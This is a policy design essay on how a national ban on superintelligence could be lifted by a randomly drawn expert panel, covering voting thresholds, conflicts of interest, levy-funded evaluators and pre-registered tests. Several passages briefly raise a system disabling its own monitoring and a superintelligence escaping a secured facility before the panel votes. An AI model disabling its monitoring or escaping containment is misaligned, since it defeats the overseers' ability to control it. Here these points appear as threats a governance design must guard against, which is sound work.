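Suppose a country bans superintelligence and wants scientists to decide when a company may build it. The law would have to include numbers, and the ones below are illustrative.

| Part of the condition | Rule | Main manipulation it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A ban, with licensed research below a capability limit. Each permission covers one system and lapses after three years unless the panel renews it. | A single mistaken vote that ends the ban for good |
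| Question asked | Has this system, with these controls, passed tests published before training, and is the estimated risk of catastrophe below a limit set in the law? | Redefining "safe" |
| Relevant community | A public register of 1,000 people in AI, computer security, statistics and safety engineering, with fixed shares for each field. | Defining the field to suit one side |
| Decision rule | A panel of 100 drawn by lot for each case, with 75 votes needed and a written decision from a named regulator within 90 days. | Packed panels and endless delay |

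Anyone who owns shares in a developer, or works for a developer or a group that campaigns on the ban, could testify but not vote, as at IARC. Members with smaller ties, such as an old research grant, could vote but would have to be a minority. The rule would need to cover both industry and campaigners, because a panel that excluded only one would lean towards the other.

Developers would pay a levy into a public fund. A 0.5% levy on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, enough for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each. The regulator would assign evaluators to companies at random and have a second team recheck some of their work, as in Gujarat. The evaluators would have access like METR's at Anthropic and the right to speak to any employee in private, and a judge would settle disputes over redactions.

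A company would state its safety claims in its application, such as that the system can't disable its own monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims. Objectors would have six months to propose tests, and the panel would adopt those that were feasible and relevant. Training could then begin in a secured facility. After the tests, the two sides would cross-examine each other before the panel, which would then vote. New objections would have to cite new evidence or a flaw in a test. A company that failed would have to wait three years to reapply, so it couldn't keep applying until it got a favorable panel.

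With a threshold of 75 votes, it would take 26 members to block an application. Requiring 90 votes would protect better against a catastrophe but would let 11 members block an application.

Drawing panels by lot makes each decision depend partly on chance. If 65% of the register supported permission, a panel would have about a 2% chance of granting it. If 80% supported it, a panel would have about an 8% chance of refusing, and a permission would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at one of its first five renewals by bad luck alone. Companies would dislike investing on those terms. Longer permissions would help them but would leave a mistaken one in force for longer.

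The design also needs an exemption that lets companies train the system before the panel votes. This answers Dean Ball's objection that a ban would prevent the research needed to lift it, but a dangerous system may then exist before anyone has judged it safe. If a superintelligence could escape from a secured facility, the panel's vote would come too late. A stricter law could allow tests only on smaller systems, but passing those tests might be weak evidence that the full-sized one is safe.

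The limit on risk is a political choice as well. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though any estimate for superintelligence would be very uncertain. They have no special authority to say whether a one-in-a-million chance is worth accepting. Legislators would have to set the limit, and a later majority could loosen it or repeal the whole law. Making the law harder to repeal would protect it from a company with friends in parliament, but also from voters who had good reasons to change their minds.
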